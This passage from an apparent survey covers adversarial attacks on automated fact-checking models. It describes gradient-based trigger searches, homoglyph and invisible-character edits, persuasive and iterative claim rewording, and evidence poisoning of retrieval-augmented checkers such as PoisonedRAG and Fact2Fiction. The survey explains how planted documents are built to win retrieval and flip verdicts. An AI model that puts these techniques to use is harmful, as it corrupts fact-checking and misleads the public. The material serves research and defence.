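Training the main model then aims to reduce the error of this combined prediction, measured as −log *p*(correct verdict). Suppose the main model gives each of two verdicts 50%, and the claim-only model gives Refuted 90% because the claim contains "did not". The combined prediction is then also 90% Refuted. If Refuted is correct, the error is only 0.11, compared with 0.69 for the main model alone, and the main model changes little. If Supported is correct, the error is 2.30 and the main model changes a lot. It therefore learns mostly from claims on which the shortcut fails. When the claim-only model gives both verdicts equal probability, training proceeds as usual. After training, the main model is used alone.

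Product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on the symmetric test from 56.49% to 66.25%. A variant that directly reduces the weight of claims the claim-only model gets right reached 64.02%. The effect on ordinary claims is less clear. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report 86.46% for product of experts, slightly above 85.99% for normal training, but *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) quotes their result as 84.46%.

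A claim-only model helps only if the designer already knows the shortcut is in the claims. *Learning from others' mistakes* avoids this requirement by using a small, weak model, TinyBERT, to capture whatever shortcuts are easy to learn. Accuracy on the symmetric test rose by less than with a claim-only model, from 55.13% to 59.95%, and accuracy on ordinary claims fell from 85.61% to 81.97%.

Xu and colleagues left training alone and corrected the answers afterwards. Their method, CLEVER, trains one model on claims with evidence and another on claims alone, then subtracts the second model's output from the first's:

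debiased output = output with evidence − output from the claim alone

They call this counterfactual because the second output estimates what the answer would have been without evidence. In one of their examples, the claim and the evidence disagree about which US states allow execution by electric chair, with one listing Idaho where the other lists Virginia. The model with evidence still gave Supported 89% and Refuted 11%, apparently because "is" often goes with Supported in the training data. The claim-only model gave 98% and 2%. Subtracting the second output from the first leaves −0.09 for Supported and +0.09 for Refuted, so the verdict correctly changes to Refuted.

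With two possible verdicts, this rule picks whichever one the model rates as more likely with the evidence than without it. It can therefore reverse a correct answer if the claim-only model gives that answer a slightly higher probability than the full model does. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that subtraction can also remove useful information when a claim contains no obvious shortcut.

The comparison used three sets, including a "hard" set containing only claims that a claim-only model gets wrong and a "reworded" set from the attacks by Thorne and colleagues. CrossAug, one of the methods compared, adds training examples by negating claims and editing the evidence to match.

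| Method | Symmetric | Hard | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no repair | 72.08% | 78.05% | 61.93% |
| Reweighting | 73.39% | 78.43% | 64.52% |
| Product of experts | 76.43% | 80.51% | 67.21% |
| CrossAug | 78.88% | 82.19% | 61.72% |
| CLEVER | 84.73% | 90.17% | 68.34% |

The unrepaired BERT scores much higher on the symmetric set here than in the earlier studies, probably because Xu and colleagues trained it without NotEnoughInfo claims. CLEVER gains 12.65 percentage points on that set, which they report as a 17.55% improvement relative to BERT's original score. The hard set also favours CLEVER by design. Every claim in it misleads a claim-only model, so subtracting such a model's output moves the prediction toward the correct label. The reworded claims are a fairer test, and on them CLEVER beat product of experts by only about one point.

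Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is for naturally occurring claims. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* describes the problem as worse in FEVER's artificial claims, but Xu and colleagues suspect the opposite, because real datasets also contain misleading associations with names. If many false claims in a dataset mention Donald Trump, a model may learn to treat his name as a sign of falsehood.

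The survey by Liu and colleagues covers 53 attacks, of which 13 have published defences: 10 of the 38 attacks on claims, 2 of the 13 on evidence, and the hand-written symmetric pairs. Eight of the defences address the symmetric pairs, so research has concentrated on a single weakness. The count of 13 also overstates the protection available. For three of the claim attacks, the only defence is CLEVER, which does not target them directly. For another seven, the survey credits the Columbia team's repairs, which did not improve verdicts on multi-hop claims with dates and slightly worsened verdicts on claims with replaced words.

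### Distractors and trigger words

Other language-processing models take shortcuts. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Jia and Liang tested systems that answer questions about a passage. They added a distractor to the passage, a sentence that resembles the question but does not change the answer. In the invented dam example, the question might be when the Tarrow Dam opened, and the distractor might say that the Morrow Bridge opened in 1971. A person would know the bridge is irrelevant, but a model that looks for a date near the word "opened" may answer 1971.

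Unlike a distractor of this kind, which has to suit its passage, a universal trigger works on many different inputs. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace et al., 2019) finds triggers with a method from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi et al., 2018). Trying every word in the vocabulary on every input would take too long, so the method uses the model's gradients to estimate which words are worth trying. This requires white-box access.

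A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The attacker starts with a harmless word such as "a" and calculates a loss, which is low when the model gives the wrong verdict that the attacker wants. The gradient of the loss shows how it would change if each number in the embedding moved slightly. HotFlip then chooses the word *w* with the lowest value of

(**e**<sub>*w*</sub> − **e**<sub>current</sub>) · **g**

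where **e** stands for an embedding and **g** for the gradient. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, the current word were (1, 0) and the gradient were (0.5, −2). For a candidate at (0.8, 0.6), the difference is (−0.2, 0.6), and the estimated change in the loss is −0.1 − 1.2 = −1.3. For a candidate at (1.4, 0.1), it is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. The first word is more promising. To find a universal trigger, the attacker averages the gradient over many inputs. The result is only an estimate, because a gradient describes small movements and another word's embedding may be far away.

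Atanasova and colleagues applied this search to a RoBERTa fact-checker. Its F1 on Supported claims was 0.938. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both how often the model is right when it gives a verdict and how many of the claims with that verdict it finds. When the team put one of the ten best triggers for Refuted in front of each claim, F1 fell to an average of 0.060. With the trigger "Nothing", it fell to 0.014.

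But "nothing", like "none" in the earlier example, often makes a true claim false. To avoid this, the team added a second model that scores how similar two sentences are in meaning, and searched for words that fooled the fact-checker while preserving the claim's meaning. Negative words had made up 8 of the 18 leading triggers, but now only one was negative. The attack also became much weaker, with F1 on Supported claims falling only to 0.702, so much of the original effect had probably come from changing the claims' meaning.

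The altered claims still read badly because each began with a stray word. Atanasova and colleagues therefore trained GPT-2 to write new claims from a piece of evidence and a list of five trigger words. They kept a claim only if it contained a trigger and a separate model assigned it the intended verdict. One result, "Cyprus is a major tourist destination", contains the trigger "major" and follows directly from its evidence, but the fact-checker misclassified it.

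The team then had people label and rate 312 of these claims, half written with each set of triggers. The fact-checker's F1, averaged over the three verdicts, was 0.866 on the original FEVER claims. It fell to 0.534 on claims with the first triggers and to 0.635 on claims with the meaning-preserving triggers. The second group read slightly better and had the intended verdict more often. But the automatic check was unreliable, and the intended verdicts scored only 0.607 in F1 against people's labels. Some claims were odd, such as "Uganda is against the African Great Lakes region". The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the triggers from the effect of GPT-2's writing style, which may account for some of the errors.

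Researchers later used similar searches to find text that defeats the safety training of chat models.

### Irrelevant sentences and reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, which might help them recognise and ignore irrelevant text. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) tested this on maths problems with an automated method called CatAttack. GPT-4o added text to a problem, a cheaper model called DeepSeek V3 tried to solve it, and another model checked the answer. If the answer was right, GPT-4o tried again, up to 20 times. This produced successful attacks on 574 of the 1,618 problems that DeepSeek V3 could normally solve. About 114 of those attacks also worked on DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model.

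People then checked the problems that R1 had apparently got wrong. Only about 60% still meant the same as the originals, and R1 had made a real mistake on about 80% of those. From these cases, Rajeev and colleagues chose three additions that could go at the end of any problem: advice about saving money, a fact about how much cats sleep, and a question suggesting a wrong number as the answer.

They tested the additions on 225 other problems and report that the three together tripled R1's error rate, from 1.5% to 4.5%. But a problem counted as an error if R1 got it wrong with any of the three additions, so R1 had three chances to fail. If R1 had an independent 1.5% chance of error on each attempt, it would fail at least once in three attempts about 4.4% of the time with no added text. The same calculation for a smaller model trained on R1's answers gives 8.2%, slightly more than the 8.0% observed.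 Errors on the same problem are not fully independent, but the tripling is still weak evidence that the additions caused the errors.

The results for single sentences are more informative, although they are based on only a few wrong answers. R1's error rate rose by a factor of 1.7 with the savings advice and doubled with the suggested number. According to the paper's summary, the cat fact more than doubles the chance of an error, but if the results list the additions in the same order as the examples, the cat fact had no effect on R1.

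The suggested number is also more relevant to the problem than the cats, and R1 used it as a clue in one geometry problem. The correct answer was 61, but the added question suggested it might be around 175. R1's response grew from 2,346 tokens to 16,420. After reaching a contradiction, R1 cited the suggestion of a number near 175 and gave that as its answer.

Later tests also suggest that distractors do more harm when they resemble useful information. *DAGGER* (2026) added irrelevant details to maths problems in Bengali. Quantities belonging to another person or thing in the story did the most damage. Reasoning models lost between 14.2 and 19.9 percentage points of accuracy, while one small model without reasoning training fell from 53.7% to 13.0%. The reasoning models were more robust, but they used about five times as many tokens.

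Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, ran a broader test on 11 datasets, covering tasks such as answering questions from documents, solving maths problems and using software tools. They added either an unrelated document, an unrelated chat, or a "hard negative", a passage written to look relevant without helping. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model in 2025, scored as follows on two of the datasets:

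| Added text | Questions needing several documents (MultihopRAG) | Competition maths (AIME 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 87.7 |
| Unrelated document | 81.0 | 81.3 |
| Unrelated chat | 82.8 | 83.3 |
| Hard negative | 33.0 | 83.2 |

Unrelated text lowered the model's score by a few points on both tasks. The hard negatives did little extra harm in maths, but the score collapsed when the model had to answer from documents, which is close to what a fact-checker does when it searches for evidence. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was less vulnerable, falling only from 77.0 to 72.4 on the same questions.

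The largest drop Lee and colleagues report, about 80% for a small DeepSeek model, depends heavily on their use of the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down. The model scored 0.8 out of 100 on one tool-use test. With an ordinary average, its drop across the 11 datasets is about 45%.

With hard negatives present, prompting Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to ignore distractions raised its average score only from 24.6 to 25.0. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers during training, raised the score to 31.5. Adding a reward for picking out the helpful information in its reasoning raised it to 33.4. *Seirênes* (2026) extends this kind of training by having the model practise against distractions that change as it learns.

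## Rewording claims to fool fact-checkers built on large language models

The rewriting rules and trigger words in the earlier experiments exploited patterns that small classifiers had learned from FEVER's training claims. A large language model can judge claims without training on FEVER, so attackers need other methods. Researchers have tried misspellings, altered numbers, persuasive language and automated rewording repeated until a checker fails. All four can change verdicts, but the reported success rates depend heavily on whether the altered claims keep their original meaning.

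The rates were also measured on older models. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o or small open models. The newest model in any of them is the August 2025 version of GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced.

### Misspellings, look-alike letters and invisible characters

In *FACTEVAL*, Mamta and Cocarascu (2025) made 17 kinds of small edit to FEVER's test claims and left the evidence unchanged. Some edits repeat a word, jumble the word order or add "and true is true" three times at the end. Others change characters. Deleting a letter turns "novel" into "novl", look-alike letters turn "Annie" into "Aññie", and digits in place of letters turn "Scandal is a Mexican band" into "5candal is a M3xican band". A program picks the places to edit at random, so the attacker needs no access to the model.

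Character edits work because a computer stores every character as a code. An "ñ" looks much like an "n" but has a different code, so swapping one for the other may split a name that the model usually receives as one familiar token into several unfamiliar ones. Invisible characters, which Boucher and colleagues studied in 2022, have the same effect. They have a code but no visible shape, so an attacker can put one inside a word without changing how it looks. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2026) lists invisible characters among the edits that disrupt tokens and reduce accuracy.

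Mamta and Cocarascu tested three small language models and a BERT model they trained on FEVER. The table gives the accuracy of BERT and two of the language models. Mistral 7B had six worked examples in its prompt, while Gemma 7B had only instructions. The figures for look-alike letters and digits are for the heavier of two settings.

| Edit | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 77.4% | 94.0% |
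| Adjectives replaced by synonyms | 81.2% | 74.3% | 81.4% |
| Typing error | 78.2% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Look-alike letters | 69.7% | 66.7% | 70.9% |
| Jumbled word order | 59.9% | 65.0% | 73.2% |
| Digits for letters | 43.0% | 50.9% | 48.7% |

Typing errors lowered the two language models' scores by 5 to 6 percentage points, compared with 19 for BERT. Replacing characters with digits lowered scores by far the most, but the heavier setting replaces half of the characters, and many people would struggle to read the result. Such a claim hardly fits the definition of an adversarial example, which a careful person should judge correctly.

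Some of the losses probably have other causes. BERT scored between 81% and 82% after six different edits, including expanding contractions and writing numbers as words. Many claims contain no contraction or number, so losses this similar suggest that something else also differed between the original and edited tests. Other edits changed the correct verdict. In one published example, swapping characters changed 1997 to 1979 in a claim about when *No Way Out* was released. Llama 3 8B and Gemma correctly answered Refuted, because the new date is wrong, but Mamta and Cocarascu counted this as an error.

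Retraining BERT on edited claims helped against some edits. Its accuracy on claims with a quarter of their characters replaced by digits rose from 51.7% to 79.0%, and it still scored about 93% on unedited claims. It did not improve on claims with swapped characters. Mamta and Cocarascu instead gave Mistral six edited examples in the prompt, which reduced the damage from digits and jumbled words but increased it for most of the other edits.

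Look-alike and invisible characters also have a simpler remedy. The Unicode standard, which assigns characters their codes, includes a list of characters that people confuse, and Mamta and Cocarascu used it to create their edits. A developer could use the same list to change many look-alikes back, and delete the invisible characters, before the model reads the claim.

### Altered numbers

A changed number usually looks less suspicious than a misspelling. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) altered numbers in 260 true and 604 false claims that fact-checkers had already examined. They supplied the evidence with each claim, so the tests measure how well models read evidence, not how well they search for it.

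Some of the changes keep a true claim true. Software can write "12" as "twelve", round "1,025 dollars" to "about 1000 dollars", or replace "25 percent" with "between 20 and 30 percent". Other changes make a true claim false, for instance by raising a number by 10% and writing it in words, or by putting a minus sign before a percentage. Aarnes and Setty checked the altered claims by hand and removed invalid ones.

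The table shows how often each model gave the correct verdict when it had instructions but no examples. The correct verdict is True in the first two columns of figures and False in the last two.

| Model | Original true claims | Exact number replaced by a range | Wrong number in words | Minus sign added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 55.3% | 73.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 82.7% | 43.9% | 83.6% | 54.9% |
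| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 71.5% | 61.7% | 82.6% | 58.8% |
| o3 | 75.8% | 77.7% | 85.0% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5 | 76.2% | 73.4% | 86.4% | 33.3% |

The ranges are the clearest adversarial examples, because the claim stays true and the evidence still supports it. They misled GPT-4o and Gemini with reasoning off on many claims, but had little effect on the reasoning models o3 and GPT-5. Aarnes and Setty also tested Gemini, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 with reasoning on and off, and reasoning reduced the loss for all three.

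The false numbers instead test whether a model notices a new error. GPT-5 caught 86% of the wrong numbers written in words but missed most of the minus signs, which models often treated as misplaced hyphens. Only 51 claims had this change, and a person might also read the sign as a misplaced hyphen.

Replacing the digits with "#" signs lowered accuracy the most. GPT-4o gave the expected answer for only 19.3% of these claims and GPT-5 for 19.7%. But the expected answer was False, and hiding a number makes a claim impossible to check, not false. These scores are therefore weak evidence of whether the models can compare figures.

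Showing a model one example of each kind of change made it more likely to reject claims. Gemini with reasoning then rejected 88.2% of the claims with a minus sign, up from 58.8%. However, it accepted only 63.1% of the unaltered true claims, down from 71.5%, so part of the apparent improvement comes from the model answering False more often.

Both Gemini and Qwen3 produced longer reasoning when they were wrong. Gemini averaged 877 reasoning tokens on its errors and 635 on its correct answers. Aarnes and Setty attribute this partly to "overthinking", but difficult claims would also lead to longer reasoning and more errors.

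### Persuasive language

False claims in disinformation campaigns are rarely as plain as those in FEVER. Campaigns appeal to patriotism, cite popular opinion or use vague language. Leite and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, rewrite claims with 23 such techniques. To test whether the rewritten claims kept their original verdicts, an annotator compared 690 of them with the evidence, without seeing the originals. Appeals to fear preserved the verdict only 7% of the time, and the failures were usually too vague or subjective to check. The team kept only the 15 techniques that preserved the verdict more than 80% of the time.

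Leite and colleagues then tested three checkers trained on fact-checking data, one built on RoBERTa and two on small language models. They compared a "blind" attacker, who picks one of the 15 techniques at random, with an "oracle" attacker, who tries all 15 on each claim and keeps the version that pushes the checker furthest towards the wrong answer. The table shows accuracy on FEVER when the checkers had the correct evidence.

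| Claims | RoBERTa | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.3% | 90.3% | 91.4% |
| Synonyms | 84.5% | 81.5% | 83.3% |
| Persuasion, random technique | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.0% |
| Persuasion, most damaging technique | 16.4% | 12.7% | 15.0% |

A version of Llama 3 8B that was not trained on FEVER was also vulnerable, so that training does not explain the weakness. Its score fell from 89.3% to 77.1% with a random technique and to 15.3% with the most damaging one.

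The figures for the most damaging technique are much less reliable than those for a random one. About 10% of the claims rewritten with the 15 accepted techniques did not keep their original verdict. If these failures were independent, 79% of claims would have at least one invalid version among the 15. An attacker who looks for the version that changes the answer most will tend to find the invalid ones, but the annotator checked a random sample, not the versions this attacker chose. The simpler attacks in the comparison also had only one attempt per claim.

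Random persuasion mostly made the RoBERTa checker reject true claims. Given the correct evidence, the checker rejected 39.2% of the true FEVER claims it had previously accepted, but accepted only 7.0% of the false ones it had previously rejected. The attack would therefore be more useful for discrediting true reports than for getting false ones approved.

Vague wording, which Leite and colleagues call obfuscation, was the main exception. It made the checker accept 38% of the false FEVER claims it had previously caught. On FEVEROUS, a related dataset with longer claims and more evidence per claim, the figure was 15%. One false claim was that the Malaysian plover, a bird, incubates its eggs for 50 days, when the evidence gives about 30. The rewritten claim replaces the bird's name with "the species" and the 50 days with "approximately one and a half months". It is still false, but harder to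 compare with the evidence.

Another technique, repetition, states a true part of the claim twice and leaves the false part unchanged. It got 25% of the false FEVER claims past the checker. Attacks on someone's reputation and changes of subject rarely worked once the checker had the evidence.

At least one published example of a successful attack is a labelling mistake. FEVER labels as false the claim that *Honeymoon* is Lana Del Rey's third major-label record. An appeal to "true fans of American music" changed the checker's answer to True. But according to the evidence, the album is her fourth studio album and third major-label record, so the checker's second answer was right.

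Vague wording also makes the evidence harder to find. Leite and colleagues measured the share of the correct pages that appeared in the first five search results. On FEVER, vague wording lowered this share by 53 percentage points for a search that matches words and by 42 points for one that compares meanings. Repetition had little effect on either search, since it keeps the claim's distinctive words.

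Failed searches matter because current checkers depend heavily on what they retrieve. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, replacing the retrieved evidence with the correct evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points across models. Poor evidence can be worse than none, as when language models checking climate claims from social media were less accurate with the results of a word-matching search than with the claim alone.

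### Rewording a claim until the checker fails

Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DECEIVE-AFC*, attacked checkers that search the web for themselves. They used three families of rewording, with ten strategies in all. Applied to the invented claim that the Tarrow Dam opened in 1962, they might look like this:

| Aim | Strategies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mislead the search | Rare synonyms, indirect names, extra background, key words spread across the sentence | The barrage above Tarrow village entered service in 1962 |
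| Confuse the reasoning | Irrelevant true statements, nested clauses, conditional phrasing, double negatives | It is not the case that the Tarrow Dam did not open in 1962 |
| Add steps | Indirect references, simple facts restated as relations between several things | The Tarrow Dam opened in the year of the Cuban missile crisis |

Claims with added steps resemble the multi-hop claims of the FEVER contest, but here software chooses the strategy and revises the claim. GPT-4o first rewrites the claim. A version of GPT-4o with web search then checks the new wording and gives a verdict and a justification, so the attacker doesn't have to query the real target. Another copy of GPT-4o compares this verdict and justification with those for the original claim.

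A separate component, the semantic guard, tests whether the meaning has changed. It scores how similar the two claims are in meaning and requires a score of at least 0.85. It also uses a second model to check that each claim entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A planner then stops the process, requests another revision or switches strategy, for up to ten rounds.

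Ou and colleagues took their test claims from MOCHEG, a dataset of real claims that fact-checkers had examined. They excluded claims without enough information, leaving 817 true and 825 false ones. They replaced a claim with its reworded version only if that version passed the final checks on meaning. They then gave the claims to three systems. DEFAME plans its own searches, HiSS splits a claim into smaller claims and checks each through a series of questions, and LEMMA writes several search queries and adds the results to the model's reasoning.

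For comparison, they tried four of FactEval's edits: digits for letters, look-alike letters, swapped characters and phonetic spelling.

| Checker | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | DECEIVE-AFC success rate | Success rates of spelling edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 77.5% | 61.9% | 19.5% | 4.3–8.5% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 51.1% | 18.8% | 6.7–12.1% |
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 53.7% | 31.4% | 5.8–8.9% |
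| Substitute checker | 90.5% | 57.4% | 36.6% | not tested |

After the attack, LEMMA and DEFAME did little better than guessing, which would be right about half the time. The spelling edits were much weaker, but they are random and, unlike the attack, were not refined over ten rounds. The table omits the result for replacing letters with digits on HiSS, because HiSS refused to judge many of those claims.

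DEFAME was the most accurate of the three target systems before the attack and the most vulnerable to it. Ou and colleagues do not name the language models behind the three systems. DEFAME might have been more vulnerable because of its design, or because its model resembled the substitute model used to develop the attack.

If the paper's precision and recall figures treat true claims as the positive class, the attack raised the share of false claims that the substitute checker accepted from about 4% to 25%, and the share of true claims that it rejected from about 15% to 60%. Most of the damage was to true claims, as with persuasive language. On the same assumption, LEMMA showed the opposite pattern, accepting about 77% of the false claims after the attack.

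Ou and colleagues also compared the justifications that checkers gave for their verdicts on the original and reworded claims. They found that the justifications differed more when the attack succeeded, and took this as a sign that rewording changes how a checker uses evidence. But a checker that reverses its verdict has to give a different justification, so the difference doesn't show which step failed.

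### Testing whether the claim is still the same

DECEIVE-AFC applied looser rules to its final results than it did during the attack. The required similarity fell from 0.85 to 0.70, and a reworded claim no longer had to entail the original and be entailed by it, only to avoid contradicting it. "The Tarrow Dam opened in the twentieth century" does not contradict a claim that the dam opened in 1962, but it would also be true if the dam had opened in 1958. The main protection against such changes is that people reviewed the claims that passed only the looser tests. Ou and colleagues do not report how many claims needed this review or how often the reviewers agreed.

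They tested rewording without the semantic guard. The share of claims that changed the substitute checker's verdict rose slightly, from 42.1% to 43.3%, but the share that also passed the final checks on meaning fell from 36.6% to 23.1%. Counting only changed verdicts would therefore make the attack look slightly better without the guard, even though only about 53% of those changes were valid, compared with about 87% with the guard.

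*AtomEval* (Cen, 2026) found a similar problem with rewritten FEVER claims. Annotators examined 420 of them and judged 217, or 52%, invalid. One original claim dates the film *Reign Over Me* to 2010, when the evidence gives 2007. An invalid rewrite changes the year to 2007, which removes the error the checker was supposed to find. A valid rewrite adds talk of "insider reports" but keeps 2010.

To find such changes automatically, Cen's software splits each claim into small facts with a subject, a relation, an object and sometimes a modifier, such as a date, and compares the facts before and after rewriting. Cen used it to re-examine several kinds of attack on a version of Llama 3 8B trained on FEVER, starting from false claims that the model had judged correctly. Style rewrites by Mistral 7B had a success rate of 55.8% before the validity check and 33.5% after it. For GPT-4's rewrites, the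 rate fell from 8.2% to 6.3%. GPT-4 stayed closer to the original claims, which may be one reason its rewrites fooled the Llama model less often.

Even the corrected rates may be too high. Cen's score starts at 1 and drops for different kinds of damage, but losing every fact in the original claim lowers it by only 0.3. The program rejects a claim outright only if one part of a fact changes while the other three stay the same. It also misses some contradictions that a reader has to infer.

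The rewording in DECEIVE-AFC may also work without changing a claim's meaning, by stopping the checker's search from finding a published fact-check. Ou and colleagues note that the substitute checker can often find such an article containing the original claim and its verdict, which helps explain its 90.5% accuracy before the attack. A new false story would have no such article, so the attack could affect it less, though the checker might also be less accurate on new stories to begin with.

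Ou and colleagues suggest two defences but test neither. One is to train the checker on pairs of original and reworded claims, though FactEval's mixed results with much simpler edits suggest this may not help against every kind of rewording. The other is to check the search queries and the quality of the sources before the model gives a verdict. This could correct a query that is missing the dam's name, and could also help against attackers who leave the claim unchanged and plant false documents for the search to find.

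## Planting false evidence for a fact-checker to find

An attacker can change a fact-checker's verdict without changing the claim by adding false documents to the collection that the checker searches. Researchers call this evidence poisoning. It works only if the checker's search returns a planted document and the model that reads it then changes its verdict. For example, a planted page dating the Tarrow Dam to 1962 fails if two hundred other pages rank above it, or if it ranks first but the model still uses the encyclopaedia's date of 1958.

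The two requirements can conflict. A page that contains only the sentence "The Tarrow Dam opened in 1962" is the closest match to a search for that sentence, but merely repeating the claim gives a model little reason to believe it over the encyclopaedia.

### Early tests on FEVER

In 2022, Du, Bosselut and Manning tested three FEVER systems in *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*. They used each claim as a headline for which Grover, a language model trained on news, wrote ten articles. They then split the articles into paragraphs, which added nearly a million texts to FEVER's 5.4 million Wikipedia passages. The main tests used only claims labelled Refuted or NotEnoughInfo, so the attack worked by pushing verdicts towards Supported.

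The accuracy of a system called CorefBERT fell from 73.1% to 28.6%, or to 34.8% when only one planted sentence could reach the classifier. Claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes were the easiest to attack. CorefBERT's accuracy on these dropped from 72.1% to 17.5%, compared with a drop from 74.0% to 39.6% on refuted claims, where some genuine evidence contradicted the planted text.

Text written for a particular claim did far more harm than a much larger amount of ordinary web text. CorefBERT still scored 70.4% when Du and colleagues added 74 million passages from online news in place of the targeted text. But few people publish lies about the subjects of FEVER's claims, so the gap might be smaller for disputed topics. Grover also copied the claim word for word in about 20% of cases, which made those articles unusually easy to match to the claim.

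In *Fact-Saboteurs*, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2022) compared planting false evidence with hiding true evidence. To hide a sentence, an attacker can put look-alike letters in it or paraphrase it so that the relevant detail disappears. Look-alike letters cut one system's accuracy on supported claims from 89.0% to 39.6%, mostly by changing verdicts to NotEnoughInfo. But this worked only when the altered sentence replaced the original, which requires control over the source.

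Planting false evidence doesn't require such control. Abdelnabi and Fritz trained a model to rewrite genuine sentences so that they agreed with a false claim, then added the new sentences to the collection. Accuracy on refuted claims fell from 71.2% to 38.4%, although the true sentences were still there. Adding just one sentence lowered accuracy to 44%. The attack rarely made the system reject a true claim. The system seemed to react to any sentence that agreed with the claim, perhaps because it treated shared words as agreement, the same problem Thorne and Vlachos suspected.

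### PoisonedRAG's two conditions

Checkers built on language models use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents fetched for the question. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, stated the two requirements formally for systems of this kind that answer questions. The retriever compares the question *Q* with every text in the collection and passes the *k* most similar texts to the model. If the attacker wants the answer *R*, a planted text *P* should meet two conditions:

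- Retrieval condition: *P* is among the *k* texts most similar to *Q*.
- Generation condition: the model answers *R* when *P* is the only text it receives.

The second condition is a simplification, because in practice *P* will arrive with other texts that the attacker can't see. Zou and colleagues reason that a text that produces *R* by itself is more likely to produce it alongside other texts. This is plausible, but *P* may still fail when a genuine document contradicts it.

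To avoid the conflict between the two conditions, they build *P* from two parts:

*P* = *S* followed by *I*

A language model first writes *I*, a short passage that leads to the answer *R*. The attacker then adds *S* to make the whole text resemble the question. An attacker without access to the retriever can use the question itself as *S*. In the dam example, *P* would be the question "When did the Tarrow Dam open?" followed by a few false sentences about an opening ceremony in 1962.

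When the attacker added five such texts per question to a collection of 2,681,468 genuine ones, the system gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of the questions from one dataset. The attacker could not query the retriever or the model. Zou and colleagues also cite an estimate that someone could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, so an attacker could realistically plant a handful of texts to target a system that relies on Wikipedia.

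The 97% figure is weaker evidence about fact-checkers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *ADMIT* that poisoning studies often let the planted texts dominate what the model reads, while a fact-checker usually finds credible evidence as well. Many checkers also run several different searches for one claim, and a planted text that begins with the claim may not match any of those searches.

### Answering the checker's own questions

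*FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on checkers that divide a claim into smaller questions. Its example of why such checkers are difficult to fool is a claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. PoisonedRAG might plant a statement that Connery's friends confirm the letter. But the checker may ask which publication first reported the letter, and genuine pages trace the story to Scoopertino, a satirical website. The planted statement doesn't answer that question, so the checker still refutes the claim.

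Fact2Fiction predicts the questions a fact-checker might ask about a claim and plants answers to them. The attacker first submits the claim to the checker and collects its verdict and published justification. A language model then lists up to ten likely questions and writes a false answer to each, planning the answers together so that they don't contradict one another.

The justification shows which facts the false answers need to counter. In another example, a checker refutes the claim that New Zealand's new Food Bill bans gardening, explaining that the bill slightly limits community gardens but protects people's right to grow their own food. A general false answer would be that the bill restricts gardening. Fact2Fiction instead attacks the point the checker relied on, describing strict registration rules for sharing and trading food that supposedly limit private gardening too.

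The attack also uses the justification to decide how many documents to spend on each question. The model gives question *k* a weight *w*<sub>k</sub> from 0 to 10 according to its importance in the justification. With *m* documents in total, the question receives

*m*<sub>k</sub> = *m* × *w*<sub>k</sub> ÷ (sum of all the weights)

rounded to a whole number. With eight documents and three questions weighted 8, 4 and 4, the first question gets four documents and the others get two each. Finally, the model guesses the search queries that a checker would use for each question, writes false passages of up to 30 words, and puts one of the guessed queries in front of each passage.

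He and colleagues tested the attack on DEFAME, on InFact, and on a simple checker that searches once, using the claim as the query. The claims came from AVeriTeC's development set, which supplies a fixed collection of web documents for each claim. They kept only claims that the checker had correctly judged as supported or refuted before the attack, which left 265 to 274 per system. Each claim had about 823 genuine documents on average, so a poisoning rate of 1% means about eight planted documents, and 8% means about 66. Both the checkers and the attacks used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

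The table shows the attack success rate, which here is the share of verdicts that changed from Supported to Refuted or the reverse.

| Planted text | DEFAME, 1% | DEFAME, 8% | InFact, 1% | InFact, 8% | Simple, 1% | Simple, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim restated, or denied if true | 17.8% | 18.2% | 14.6% | 16.4% | 24.2% | 26.8% |
| A fixed instruction | 19.3% | 21.2% | 16.1% | 13.9% | 34.7% | 40.0% |
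| General false evidence | 24.5% | 42.4% | 31.8% | 43.4% | 25.7% | 56.6% |
| PoisonedRAG | 33.5% | 42.4% | 35.8% | 45.3% | 42.4% | 57.4% |
| Fact2Fiction | 42.4% | 63.6% | 46.0% | 59.9% | 43.4% | 65.7% |

At 1%, Fact2Fiction beat PoisonedRAG by 8.9 percentage points on DEFAME and 10.2 on InFact, but by only one point on the simple checker, which doesn't break claims into smaller questions. The system fail rate, which counts a change to any wrong verdict, reached 55.8% on DEFAME and 65.3% on InFact.

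Fact2Fiction's lead at 1% must come from the content of its passages rather than better retrieval. On DEFAME, planted text made up 64.8% of the search results under Fact2Fiction and 65.6% under PoisonedRAG. The InFact results also suggest that content matters, since planted text made up only about a quarter of the evidence at 1% but Fact2Fiction still inverted almost half of the verdicts.

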